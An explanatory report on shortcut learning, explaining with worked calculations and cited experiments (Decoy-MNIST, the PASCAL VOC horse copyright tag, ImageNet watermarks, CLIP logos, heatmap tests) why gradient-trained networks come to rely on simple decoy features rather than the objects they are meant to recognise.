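# Why neural networks trained by gradient descent pick up simple decoy features instead of real objects

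## What is a decoy, and what does it mean for a network to adopt one?

In shortcut learning, a machine-learning system picks up a decision rule that works on its training examples and on standard benchmarks made of similar examples, but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. The usual definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper's examples include a network that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another network appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. This helped it predict pneumonia because hospitals differ in how many of their patients have the disease.

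A common explanation is that gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks, favours whichever rule lowers the training error most easily, and that a cue in the corner of a picture is often easier to learn than the object in the middle.

### Training in brief

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "person" and "no person". A neural network does this by passing the pixel values through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called weights. With two categories, the network can give each image x a single score f(x), where a positive score means "person" and a negative score means "no person". The designers supply training images, each with a correct label y, which is +1 for a person and −1 otherwise.

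The label times the score is the margin, m = y·f(x). It is positive when the network is right and grows as the network becomes more confident. A loss function turns the margin into a penalty. The most common choice for classification is the log-loss, also called cross-entropy:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

When the margin m is 0, the network favors neither label and its loss on an image is 0.69. The loss is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 3.05 at a margin of −3, where the network is confidently wrong. The loss never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers it, but the reduction soon becomes tiny.

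Gradient descent starts from random weights. At each step it computes, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss, then moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers it. Each new weight is the old weight minus the learning rate (the step size) times the gradient (the slope of the loss). Training repeats this many times. In practice each step usually uses only a small random batch of images, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

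A feature is any property of the input that a network could compute and use, such as the outline of a head, the colour of the background or a mark in one corner.

Developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other, so both parts share the quirks of the same source. Statisticians call such test data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Data from different conditions, such as another archive or another hospital, are out-of-distribution (o.o.d.).

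A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why the difference matters. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on i.i.d. test pictures, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures that broke the link between location and shape, because it had learned location. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data showed which one the designers wanted.

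### Decoys and object features

A decoy is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the object the network is meant to recognise. The object feature is what the designers want the network to use, such as the shape of a person. Research papers mostly call the decoy a "spurious feature" or "shortcut feature", and the object feature a "core", "signal" or "stable" feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, note that "spurious" and "shortcut" are largely synonymous, though "spurious" often refers to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that models easily come to rely on.

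The word "decoy" in this sense comes from Decoy-MNIST, a dataset that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and put a grey patch of 4×4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the patch encoded the digit y with a brightness of 255 − 25y, so a 3 had a patch of brightness 180 and a 7 had one of 80. In the test images, the brightness was random.

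On plain MNIST, Ross and colleagues' network, which had two small hidden layers, reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing. On Decoy-MNIST it reached 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. It classified one test image of a 7 as a 3 because of the patch. When they penalised the network during training for sensitivity to the patches, test accuracy returned to the level of plain MNIST.

A network that used only the patch would score about 10% on random shades, so this one, which scored 55%, must also have learned a good deal about digits. Reliance on a decoy is therefore a matter of degree. Ross and colleagues attribute the result partly to the decoy rule not being simple and the digit rule not being complex, so a decoy need not be trivial to do harm.

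Other papers use the same name for different constructions, so their figures are not comparable. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in each of the four corners and reports a drop in accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, by Heo, Piratla and colleagues, places the decoy beside the digit, where it takes up half of the image.

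There is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, count three in circulation:

- a feature that gives high accuracy on i.i.d. data and fails when the data shift;
- a feature whose link to the label is not causal;
- a feature that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input can upset.

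The definition of a decoy used here requires only that the feature predict the label when taken on its own. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature more narrowly, as one that carries information about the label that the core feature lacks in training, and carries none in deployment. That fits the pneumonia case, where the lungs on a blurry scan may leave room for doubt and knowing the hospital helps to settle it. It fits object recognition badly, because when a person is plainly visible in a photograph, a mark in the corner adds no information about the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* and found that networks come to depend on the shortcut anyway.

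Every feature has a predictivity and an availability, whether or not a network uses it. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input, regardless of how predictive it is.

### A copyright tag on photographs of people

The following example is invented. A company trains a network to recognise whether a photograph contains a person. Many of the portraits come from one agency, which prints a small copyright tag in the bottom corner. The tag appears on 95% of the images with people and on 5% of the images without. For 10,000 training photographs, half of them with people, the counts are:

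| | Tag | No tag |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 4,750 | 250 |
| No person | 250 | 4,750 |

The rule "tag means person, no tag means no person" is right on 9,500 of the 10,000 photographs, so the tag has a predictivity of 95%. The other 500 are exceptions, where the rule gives the wrong label. The person has a predictivity of 100%, because the label records whether a person is there.

Real cases of this kind include a well-known set of horse photographs with a copyright tag, and researchers have also built similar cases on purpose. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, stamped a watermark on every picture in a set of celebrity portraits and usually made it bolder when the person was smiling. They trained a network to recognise smiles and mapped which pixels influenced its answers. For some pictures, the bold watermark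 affected the answer so strongly that the shape of the mouth made no difference.

### Testing for adoption

A network has adopted a decoy when it relies on that decoy to produce its output. We can test this by changing only the decoy and checking whether the output changes. For the invented classifier, we could paste the tag into the corner of a photograph of an empty street and compare the scores before and after, then erase the tag from a tagged portrait and compare again. If the scores barely change, the network has not adopted the tag, no matter how strongly the tag and label are correlated in the training data.

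Ordinary test accuracy cannot show whether a network has adopted a decoy. Suppose one network uses only the tag, and another uses only the person but is wrong on one photograph in twenty. Both score 95% on i.i.d. test photographs. On photographs from an archive that never prints tags, the first network always outputs "no person" and misses every person, while the second still scores 95%. Delzer and Bender observe that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training set, so a faulty model keeps scoring well throughout development. Ross and colleagues had already warned that tuning a model on such data can mislead.

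A perfect training score doesn't rule out reliance on a decoy either. A network can rely on a tag that is wrong 5% of the time and still reach 100% training accuracy. Puli and colleagues trained a very simple model, which only adds up weighted inputs, on 1,000 examples. One input always gave the right label, a second, much larger in scale, gave it 90% of the time, and nearly 300 more were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training, but scored below 40%, worse than chance, on test data where the 90% cue was wrong nine times out of ten. It had used the cue for most of the training examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise.

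A strong correlation in the data does not prove adoption either. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) states that "Statistical association is not evidence of use". The study used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava picked out ten surface patterns that went with particular labels, such as a negation in the second sentence. They had a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the logical relation the same, then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell.

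BERT, an older language network, relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a related network with stronger pretraining, relied on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by about ten in the data, but neither network used it. The researchers acknowledge that a rewritten sentence can differ in other ways too, and that rewriting removed all the patterns that occurred together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. A copyright tag is easier to isolate because one can erase its pixels without changing the rest of the photograph.

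Hermann and colleagues add a baseline to this kind of test. They feed a trained network 900 artificial inputs that combine the values of two features in every way, and check whether its answers follow the decoy or the object feature more closely. They then subtract a statistically ideal classifier's reliance on the decoy. This matters when the object feature is unreliable, because some use of the decoy is then correct. In the photograph example, the ideal reliance on the tag is zero.

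In this report, "adoptability" means how readily a particular network comes to rely on a particular decoy, given its training method and data. There is no standard measure by that name. The nearest established term, availability, is narrower because it leaves out predictivity.

The definition should include the network and its training, as the difference between BERT and RoBERTa shows. The star-and-moon network, in which every unit of a layer connected to every unit of the next, is another example. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken the location shortcut.

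How well a feature predicts the label does not by itself determine whether a network learns it. Ross and colleagues built tiny colour images that two rules sorted equally well: whether the four corner pixels matched, and whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Their network learned the corner rule from every random start they tried. When they penalised sensitivity to the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead.

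### The argument that the network will rely on the tag

The case for expecting adoption in the photograph example has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Training changes the weights only in ways that lower the loss.
2. Detecting the tag lowers the loss, and so does detecting the person.
3. Gradient descent strengthens the easier of the two rules faster, and the tag is easier.
4. Once the loss is low, little pressure remains to learn the other rule.

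Therefore the trained network relies on the tag.

Few would dispute the first two premises, since one describes the procedure and the other can be read off the table of counts. The argument depends mainly on the claims about speed and remaining pressure, and Geirhos and colleagues endorsed versions of both. They wrote that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", and that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They also held that what counts as easy depends on the architecture, the data, the loss and the optimiser together, which makes it less obvious that gradient descent is the cause.

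The claim about remaining pressure is the more doubtful of the two, because of the exceptions. Suppose the network has learned only the tag, with a margin of 3 on the 9,500 photographs where the tag is right and −3 on the 500 where it is wrong. The average loss has dropped from 0.69 to about 0.20, and roughly three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 500 exceptions. The network can reduce that part by detecting people or by memorising the 500 photographs, but not by using the tag.

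LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that, for a small network on an artificial task, SGD learns the decoy first and exponentially fast, and that the large margins the decoy produces then slow the learning of the real signal. Their full proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs grow larger. For a constant share, such as the 5% here, they report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the signal without forgetting the decoy.

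## Did a network really learn a copyright tag?

The classifier that relied on a copyright tag to recognize horses in photographs was an older kind of model, though people often retell the story as if it were a neural network. The deep network in the same study did not use the tag. In other experiments, deep networks have learned to rely on similar marks.

### The horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that was for years a standard benchmark in computer vision. Each photograph is labelled with the kinds of object it contains, out of 20 that include horses, cars and boats. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported that a copyright tag in the bottom left corner of some pictures went with the label "horse". *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019),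 by an overlapping team, is the better-known account. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The team found the tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures, in both the training and test sets. The tagged pictures came from a single horse-themed online archive.

The model that relied on the tag was a Fisher-vector classifier, which works in four steps:

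1. Software turns the picture grey and describes many small, overlapping patches by the edges in them.
2. It compares these patches with 256 typical ones, computed beforehand from the training pictures, and records how they differ on average. The resulting list of numbers is a Fisher vector.
3. It repeats this for eight areas of the picture (the whole, three strips and four quarters) and joins the eight lists into one.
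4. A linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means "horse".

Only the weights in the last step depend on the labels. These weights solve an optimisation problem with a single best answer, so any sound method arrives at the same weights, whichever feature it would pick up first. The argument for adoption is that gradient descent strengthens the easier rule *faster*. The horse case cannot support that claim because speed did not affect the result.

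The deep network was a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC.

On horses, the Fisher-vector model reached an average precision of 80.45% and the deep network 81.60%. Average precision is high when a model ranks the pictures that contain a horse above those that do not. The gap was much wider when averaged over all 20 classes, where the Fisher-vector model scored 59.99% and the deep network 72.12%.

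The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find out which pixels mattered. LRP works backwards from a model's score, dividing it at each step among the inputs according to what they contributed, until every pixel has a share. The shares form a heatmap when plotted over the picture. On a tagged horse picture, the Fisher-vector model's heatmap was hottest in the corner with the tag, while the deep network's was hottest on the horse and rider.

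The researchers then edited the pictures and found that the Fisher-vector model had learned the tag but the deep network had not. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector model no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model classified it as a horse. Erasing the tag left the deep network's output almost unchanged. Across the test set, the Fisher-vector model also found a much larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the deep network.

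Even the Fisher-vector model did not depend on the tag alone. Four out of five horse pictures had no tag, so a model that used nothing else could not have come near 80%. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the model's heatmaps automatically, with a method they call spectral relevance analysis, and found four patterns. In one the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The other two centred on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in landscape pictures. In PASCAL VOC, a tag was strong evidence of a horse but its absence was only weak evidence against one, unlike in the invented example, where a missing tag is strong evidence that there is no person.

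Retellings tend to lose these details. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as a "horse vs. car classification task" and groups it with studies of convolutional networks like its own. In fact, each model scored every picture for all 20 classes, not just horse and car. The car appeared in a picture the original researchers had edited, and the heatmap that highlighted the tag came from the Fisher-vector model, not a convolutional network.

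### Why the deep network did not use the tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the division of the picture into eight areas. Each area has its own stretch of the Fisher vector, and the tag takes up a larger share of the bottom left quarter than of the whole picture, so the SVM can give large weights to the numbers from that quarter. The researchers suspect that the same grid explains why the model recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. It classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

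They also point out that PASCAL VOC 2007 is small and lacks variety, which makes accidental patterns more likely to be useful.

They attribute the deep network's behaviour to its pretraining on ImageNet. Two of ImageNet's categories are "zebra" and "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse, so the network already had features that responded to horses when its training on PASCAL VOC began. Fine-tuning mostly had to connect those features to the new labels. If this is right, pretraining changed which rule was easiest to learn, because the network already had most of a horse detector and didn't have to build one from random weights.

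Bach and colleagues had earlier offered a different explanation. They thought the deep network was accurate enough not to need context, and that its depth and its training on many classes at once favoured combinations of natural image features over low-level features such as copyright text. Accuracy is a poor explanation for the horse images, since the two models scored almost the same on them.

Neither team separated these reasons by experiment, and the two models differed in other ways that could matter:

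- The count of one tag in five horse pictures is for the 2007 edition, which supplied the Fisher-vector model's training pictures. The deep network's fine-tuning used the 2012 edition, so it may have met the tag less often.
- The Fisher-vector model received pictures up to 480 pixels wide or high. The deep network received crops of 227 × 227 pixels from pictures that the researchers had shrunk to 256, which makes small print harder to read.
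- The deep network's training included a mirrored copy of every crop, which moved the tag to the opposite corner and reversed its lettering.

So the horse case shows only that one pretrained network did not rely on the copyright tag under conditions that made the tag less useful, not that deep networks resist such tags.

The same deep network did rely on another decoy. It needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each picture to a square by repeating the pixels at its edges. A photograph of an aeroplane in flight usually has sky at the top and bottom, so the padding above and below it formed smooth blue bands, which raised the network's score for "aeroplane".

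Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by making the pictures square in other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the "aeroplane" score of the aeroplane pictures. Random noise lowered it most, followed by a random plain colour and then sky blue. On pictures without an aeroplane, bands of a suitable plain colour raised the score. The rise was larger for landscape pictures, which need bands at the top and bottom, than for upright pictures, which need them at the sides. This is consistent with photographs taken with the camera pointing up at the sky.

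The bands were a secondary cue, and the network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself. But they weaken the case that pretraining protects against decoys. ImageNet has aeroplane categories too, so the network already had features suited to them. Lapuschkin and colleagues trace the artefact to fine-tuning, so the network picked up a decoy even though a good object feature was available from the start.

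### Marks that deep networks did adopt

Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, added marks to training pictures so that owners could publish their photographs while making them useless for training. One of their methods was a half-transparent watermark showing the picture's class number in handwritten digits. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, aeroplanes are class 0, so every aeroplane got a handwritten zero. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so its watermarks needed up to three digits. The researchers picked a random example of each digit from MNIST, so the watermark's shape varied from picture to picture.

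They trained networks from random weights on the marked pictures and tested them on clean ones:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean pictures | ImageNet, accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | over 70% | over 50% |
| With class watermarks | under 40% | under 30% |

The researchers also tested a much less visible mark. For each class, they chose a fixed, random set of pixel values and set them to full brightness. In CIFAR-10 this changed about 22 of the 3,072 values in a picture, and accuracy on clean pictures again stayed at or below 40%. On ImageNet, a network trained with such a pattern reached up to 90% accuracy on its training pictures but less than 30% on clean ones. Random cropping, flipping, rotation and brightness changes during training did not help against the pixel pattern in CIFAR-10.

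These results are strong evidence that deep networks can learn to rely on a mark, even without pretraining. However, the conditions favoured this because every training picture carried the right mark for its class, and a network that had learned to read the marks had little loss left to reduce. If the networks had learned only the marks, their accuracy on clean pictures should have been near chance (10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet), so they may also have learned something about the objects.

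A mark of this kind differs from a backdoor, a trigger that an attacker plants in training data. According to *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020), a backdoor attacker adds the trigger to pictures of many classes and changes their labels to the target class, so the trigger is the only thing in those pictures that fits the label. A natural decoy appears beside the real object, under the correct label. Anders and colleagues conclude that natural decoys influence a network much less. The marks used by Evtimov and colleagues resemble natural decoys in that the labels were all correct, but they still cut accuracy by nearly half. A decoy that appears beside the object can evidently have a large influence when it appears in every picture.

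Earlier research had found Chinese watermarks, which nobody had planted, on many pictures in ImageNet's "carton" category. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, examined how far the effect had spread. They made four sets of copies of 998 ImageNet pictures, adding a string of seven random characters at a random place in each copy. One set used Chinese characters, one Latin, one Hindi and one digits. They ran the pictures through 20 widely used networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. For each of a network's 1,000 class scores, they measured how well that score alone separated the marked pictures from the clean ones.

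Chinese characters had by far the largest effect. In GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to them, including those for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton". The classes most responsive to other kinds of characters were ones such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue. A broom has no such connection with Chinese text, so Bykov and colleagues attribute the effect to watermarks in the training pictures. Some scores fell reliably when the characters appeared, so the watermarks could also count against a class.

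This test shows that the characters affect the scores, but not how often they change a network's final answer. For that, Bykov and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which transparent Chinese watermarks on ImageNet's validation pictures lowered performance by 10.6% on average.

Their study also bears on the pretraining explanation of the horse case. Developers often keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a new last layer for their own task. Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161, another network trained on ImageNet, using a collection of pictures in 256 categories to train the new layer. The new classifier inherited the network's sensitivity to Chinese characters. The researchers reduced this sensitivity considerably by leaving out the 0.5% of the network's features that responded most strongly to the characters, and they could leave out as many as 10% without a significant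 loss of accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet can thus give a network a horse detector and a watermark detector at the same time.

### Networks trained without labels

Many recent systems start from networks that learned from pictures without category labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that these networks can also pick up decoys, even though a decoy has no label to predict during that training.

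They compared three networks of the same architecture. The training of CLIP consisted of matching pictures from the internet with the texts that accompanied them. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to match two altered versions of the same picture, for example with different cropping and colours. The researchers added a simple classifier to each network and trained it to tell apart eight kinds of truck from ImageNet. Heatmaps suggested that CLIP represented pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the lower left corner. To check this, the researchers put the logo on every test picture, so that it no longer gave any information about the class:

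| Network under the truck classifier | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with the logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without its most text-sensitive features | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Trained with labels in the usual way | 83.8% | 83.2% |

CLIP was the most accurate network on the original pictures and the only one the logo noticeably harmed. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training task, in which lettering in a picture often helps match it to its text. Since all the networks had the same architecture and used the same truck pictures, the difference must come from their earlier training.

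In pictures of fish, SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the people holding the fish. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only the test pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. They suspect the cropping used in pretraining, because a person in the centre of a picture tends to remain visible in both cropped versions. Each pretraining method makes some features easy for later classifiers to use, and those features may not belong to the object.

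A medical example from the same study has a higher error rate but weaker evidence. Kauffmann and colleagues built a classifier for COVID-19 in chest X-rays on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. It reached 88.6% accuracy with both classes weighted equally. The X-rays came from two sources, and only one of them contained any COVID-19 cases. Among the test scans from that source, the classifier wrongly reported the disease in 10 of the 25 scans from patients who did not have it (40%). That is a small sample, and the evidence that written annotations on the scans explain the errors comes largely from heatmaps.

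### What a heatmap can prove

Clark and colleagues tested whether a heatmap that highlights a mark is evidence that the network has learned to use it. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark in a fixed position. In the balanced version, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it gave no information about which animal was shown. The third version had no watermarks.

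The researchers first checked for adoption by testing every network on all three versions. They scored the networks by the probability that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, where 50% is guessing:

| Training pictures | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
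| No watermarks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks with confounded training had learned to use the watermark. It helped them as long as it went with dogs, and their score fell by 13 points when it no longer did. Their score fell less on pictures without watermarks, probably because a missing watermark lowers the "dog" score of cats and dogs alike, which leaves much of the ranking intact. The networks with balanced training did about equally well on all three tests.

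A decoy can also be a property of the whole picture, such as its brightness. In a parallel experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures in another collection. Networks trained on this collection scored 96.8% when brightness correlated with the class and 64.3% when it did not.

Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlighted the watermark about as much for the balanced cat-and-dog networks as for the confounded ones, so the heatmaps didn't reliably show whether a network had learned to use it. They tried five common methods, including two forms of LRP with the settings from the horse study. For each heatmap, they divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whichever pictures the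 network had been trained on. Across the methods, the presence of the watermark in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while the difference between confounded and balanced training accounted for 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for the networks trained without any watermarks.

The researchers conclude that the heatmaps mainly reflect how much something stands out in the test picture. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network, gave similar maps. They also reversed the numerical code for brightness, so that dark pixels had high values, and trained the networks again from scratch. The pictures looked the same, but the watermark now lowered the ratio for two of the methods.

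A heatmap can also mislead even when it correctly shows which pixels a network used. The balanced networks may have used the watermark's pixels to subtract the mark and recover the animal underneath. In that case, the mark affects the calculation, but the network has not learned to associate it with dogs.

The study covers only one type of network and the default settings of each method. The researchers also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class, which a careful reader of heatmaps might use. Still, the results show that a bright spot on a watermark does not by itself establish that the network relies on the watermark to tell the classes apart, although people often infer this.

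This criticism doesn't undermine the horse case, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also erased the tag and pasted it elsewhere. For the aeroplane bands and the truck logo, too, researchers suspected a decoy from the heatmaps and confirmed it by editing pictures. Conspicuousness also doesn't explain why the Fisher-vector model's heatmap highlighted the tag while the deep network's heatmap for the same picture did not, though this comparison is imperfect because the researchers used different LRP rules for the two models. Of these examples, the X-ray annotations have the weakest evidence. Erasing the writing from the 25 scans and running the classifier again would be a more direct test.

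## Why is a fixed tag easier to learn than a person?

A copyright tag looks the same wherever it appears, so every tagged photograph changes the same few weights in the same direction. Photographs of people vary so much that their effects on any single weight mostly cancel out. People do share some features, such as an outline, but these consist of relations between pixels, which a network has to learn to detect before it can use them.

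### The two rules as computations

A network needs only one layer to detect a tag that always has the same shape and position. The layer uses a template that gives each pixel in the corner a weight, positive where the tag is bright and zero or negative elsewhere. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold.

No single template works for people. *Pedestrian Detection Using Wavelet Templates* (Oren et al., 1997) describes them as highly non-rigid and very variable in size, shape, colour and texture. Lighting also varies, and furniture or other people may hide half the body. A rule for recognising people despite these changes has to find parts such as heads and arms, check that their arrangement is plausible, and tolerate changes in all of them.

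Before deep learning, engineers did much of the work of turning pixels into useful features by hand. Oren and colleagues replaced the pixels with wavelet coefficients, which measure contrast between neighbouring regions, so that colour and texture would not matter. Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of oriented gradients for human detection*, divided the picture into a grid and recorded the directions of the edges in each cell. A linear SVM detected people much better with these features than with earlier ones. Its final step was a weighted sum and a threshold, the same as for the tag, so most of the difficulty in detecting people is in getting from pixels to suitable features.

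### The first step of gradient descent

The tag's advantage appears in the very first step of training. Take a linear classifier, which gives each pixel x_j a weight w_j and adds up the products:

f(x) = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + b

All the weights and the constant b start at zero, so every photograph has a margin of 0. At that point the log-loss falls by half a unit per unit of margin. After one step with learning rate η, each weight is therefore

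w_j = (η/2) × (average of y·x_j over the training photographs)

Half of the 10,000 invented photographs in the earlier example show people. A tag pixel has the value 1 if the tag is present and 0 if not. The 4,750 tagged photographs with people each add 1 to the sum, the 250 tagged photographs without people each subtract 1, and the untagged photographs add nothing. The average is (4,750 − 250) / 10,000 = 0.45.

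A pixel in the middle of the picture shows clothing in the photographs of people and background in the others. Its value is +1 if it is lighter than usual and −1 if it is darker, and both values are equally common in the two classes. The true average of label times value is therefore 0. In a sample of 10,000, chance moves the average away from 0 by about 1/√10,000 = 0.01.

After one step, the tag pixel has a weight of 0.225η and the clothing pixel has a weight of about 0.005η, with a random sign. The tag also has a larger total effect on the score, even though a photograph has far more clothing and background pixels than tag pixels. If the tag covers 100 pixels, together they add 22.5η to the score of a tagged photograph. The contributions of 50,000 other pixels have random signs and largely cancel, leaving about 0.005η × √50,000 = 1.1η, so the tag's effect is about 20 times as large.

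The constant b is still zero after this step because the two classes are the same size. It is negative from the second step on, which supplies the threshold.

The calculation exaggerates the gap. Neighbouring pixels in a real photograph tend to match, so their chance deviations cancel less well than those of independent pixels. Photographers also tend to put faces near the middle, so averaging many portraits produces a blurred head rather than an even grey, which a linear classifier can make some use of.

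### Same or different

An outline is a place where the brightness changes. If the edge of a shoulder falls between two neighbouring pixels, one is light and the other dark, but which one is light depends on the coat and the wall. If the shoulder is not there, both pixels show the same wall and match.

| Left pixel | Right pixel | Relation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (light) | +1 (light) | same | no person |
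| −1 (dark) | −1 (dark) | same | no person |
| +1 (light) | −1 (dark) | different | person |
| −1 (dark) | +1 (light) | different | person |

If the four cases are equally common, each pixel is light half the time in both classes, so the average of label times value is exactly 0 for each pixel. More data would not change that.

Further training does not help either, because no weighted sum of the two pixels sorts the four cases correctly. The two "different" rows require w_1 − w_2 + b > 0 and −w_1 + w_2 + b > 0, which add up to 2b > 0. The two "same" rows require w_1 + w_2 + b < 0 and −w_1 − w_2 + b < 0, which add up to 2b < 0, so no value of b satisfies all four.

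A network with one hidden layer can solve the problem. One unit outputs x_1 − x_2 if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Another unit does the same with x_2 − x_1. Their outputs sum to 2 when the pixels differ and 0 when they match, so a threshold of 1 separates the classes. However, each unit works only if its two weights have opposite signs and similar sizes, and gradient descent has to find such weights from random starting values.

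Suppose the network already receives the relation between the pixels as an input, equal to +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The product of this input and the label averages 1. For the tag, coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, the product averages only 0.90 because of the tag's exceptions. The outline is then slightly easier to learn than the tag.

Computer scientists call the same-or-different task XOR. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, the signal is the XOR of two inputs, while a network can read the decoy from just one. Hermann and colleagues tested a more general obstacle that they call nesting. They passed the object feature through more random nonlinear layers than the decoy before giving the data to a network, which made the network rely more on the decoy.

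### What image networks have from the start

Modern image networks can work with patterns larger than single pixels. Each small filter in a convolutional network learns from every position in the picture at once. Even filters with random weights respond to contrast between neighbouring pixels. Pooling, which keeps the strongest or the average response in an area, makes small shifts matter less. A pretrained network already has good edge detectors and often detectors for parts of objects.

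With such filters, a complicated shape isn't necessarily hard to learn. In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, Reith and Wandell (2019) trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, from random weights to tell noisy pictures that contained a faint pattern from pictures that contained only noise. They compared it with an ideal observer, a formula that is given the pattern in advance and makes the best possible use of each picture. The network's sensitivity, defined as the inverse of the contrast needed to be right about three times in four, was on average 3% below the ideal for simple stripes and 6% below for a photograph of a face.

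The face was identical in every training picture, apart from the noise, and always in the same place. It was barely harder to detect than stripes, which suggests that people are hard to learn mainly because they vary, not because their shape is complex. But this result depends on the network. Two older convolutional networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, were only about half as sensitive to faces as the ideal observer.

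A fixed template can also be hard for a convolutional network to learn. Reith and Wandell scrambled the pixels of a striped pattern in the same way for every picture. ResNet-18's sensitivity was then 70% below that of an ideal observer and lower than that of a linear SVM. Scrambling doesn't affect the SVM or the ideal observer, because both can give every pixel its own weight. ResNet-18's first layer uses small filters, which contain about 2% as many weights as the ideal observer. The continuous strokes of a printed tag suit such filters much better than scattered dots do.

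A network may also recognise people without learning their shape. Skin, hair and woven cloth have textures that a small filter can detect anywhere in the picture. Researchers disagree about how much convolutional networks prefer texture to shape. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that the preference comes from the architecture and that more data will not remove it.

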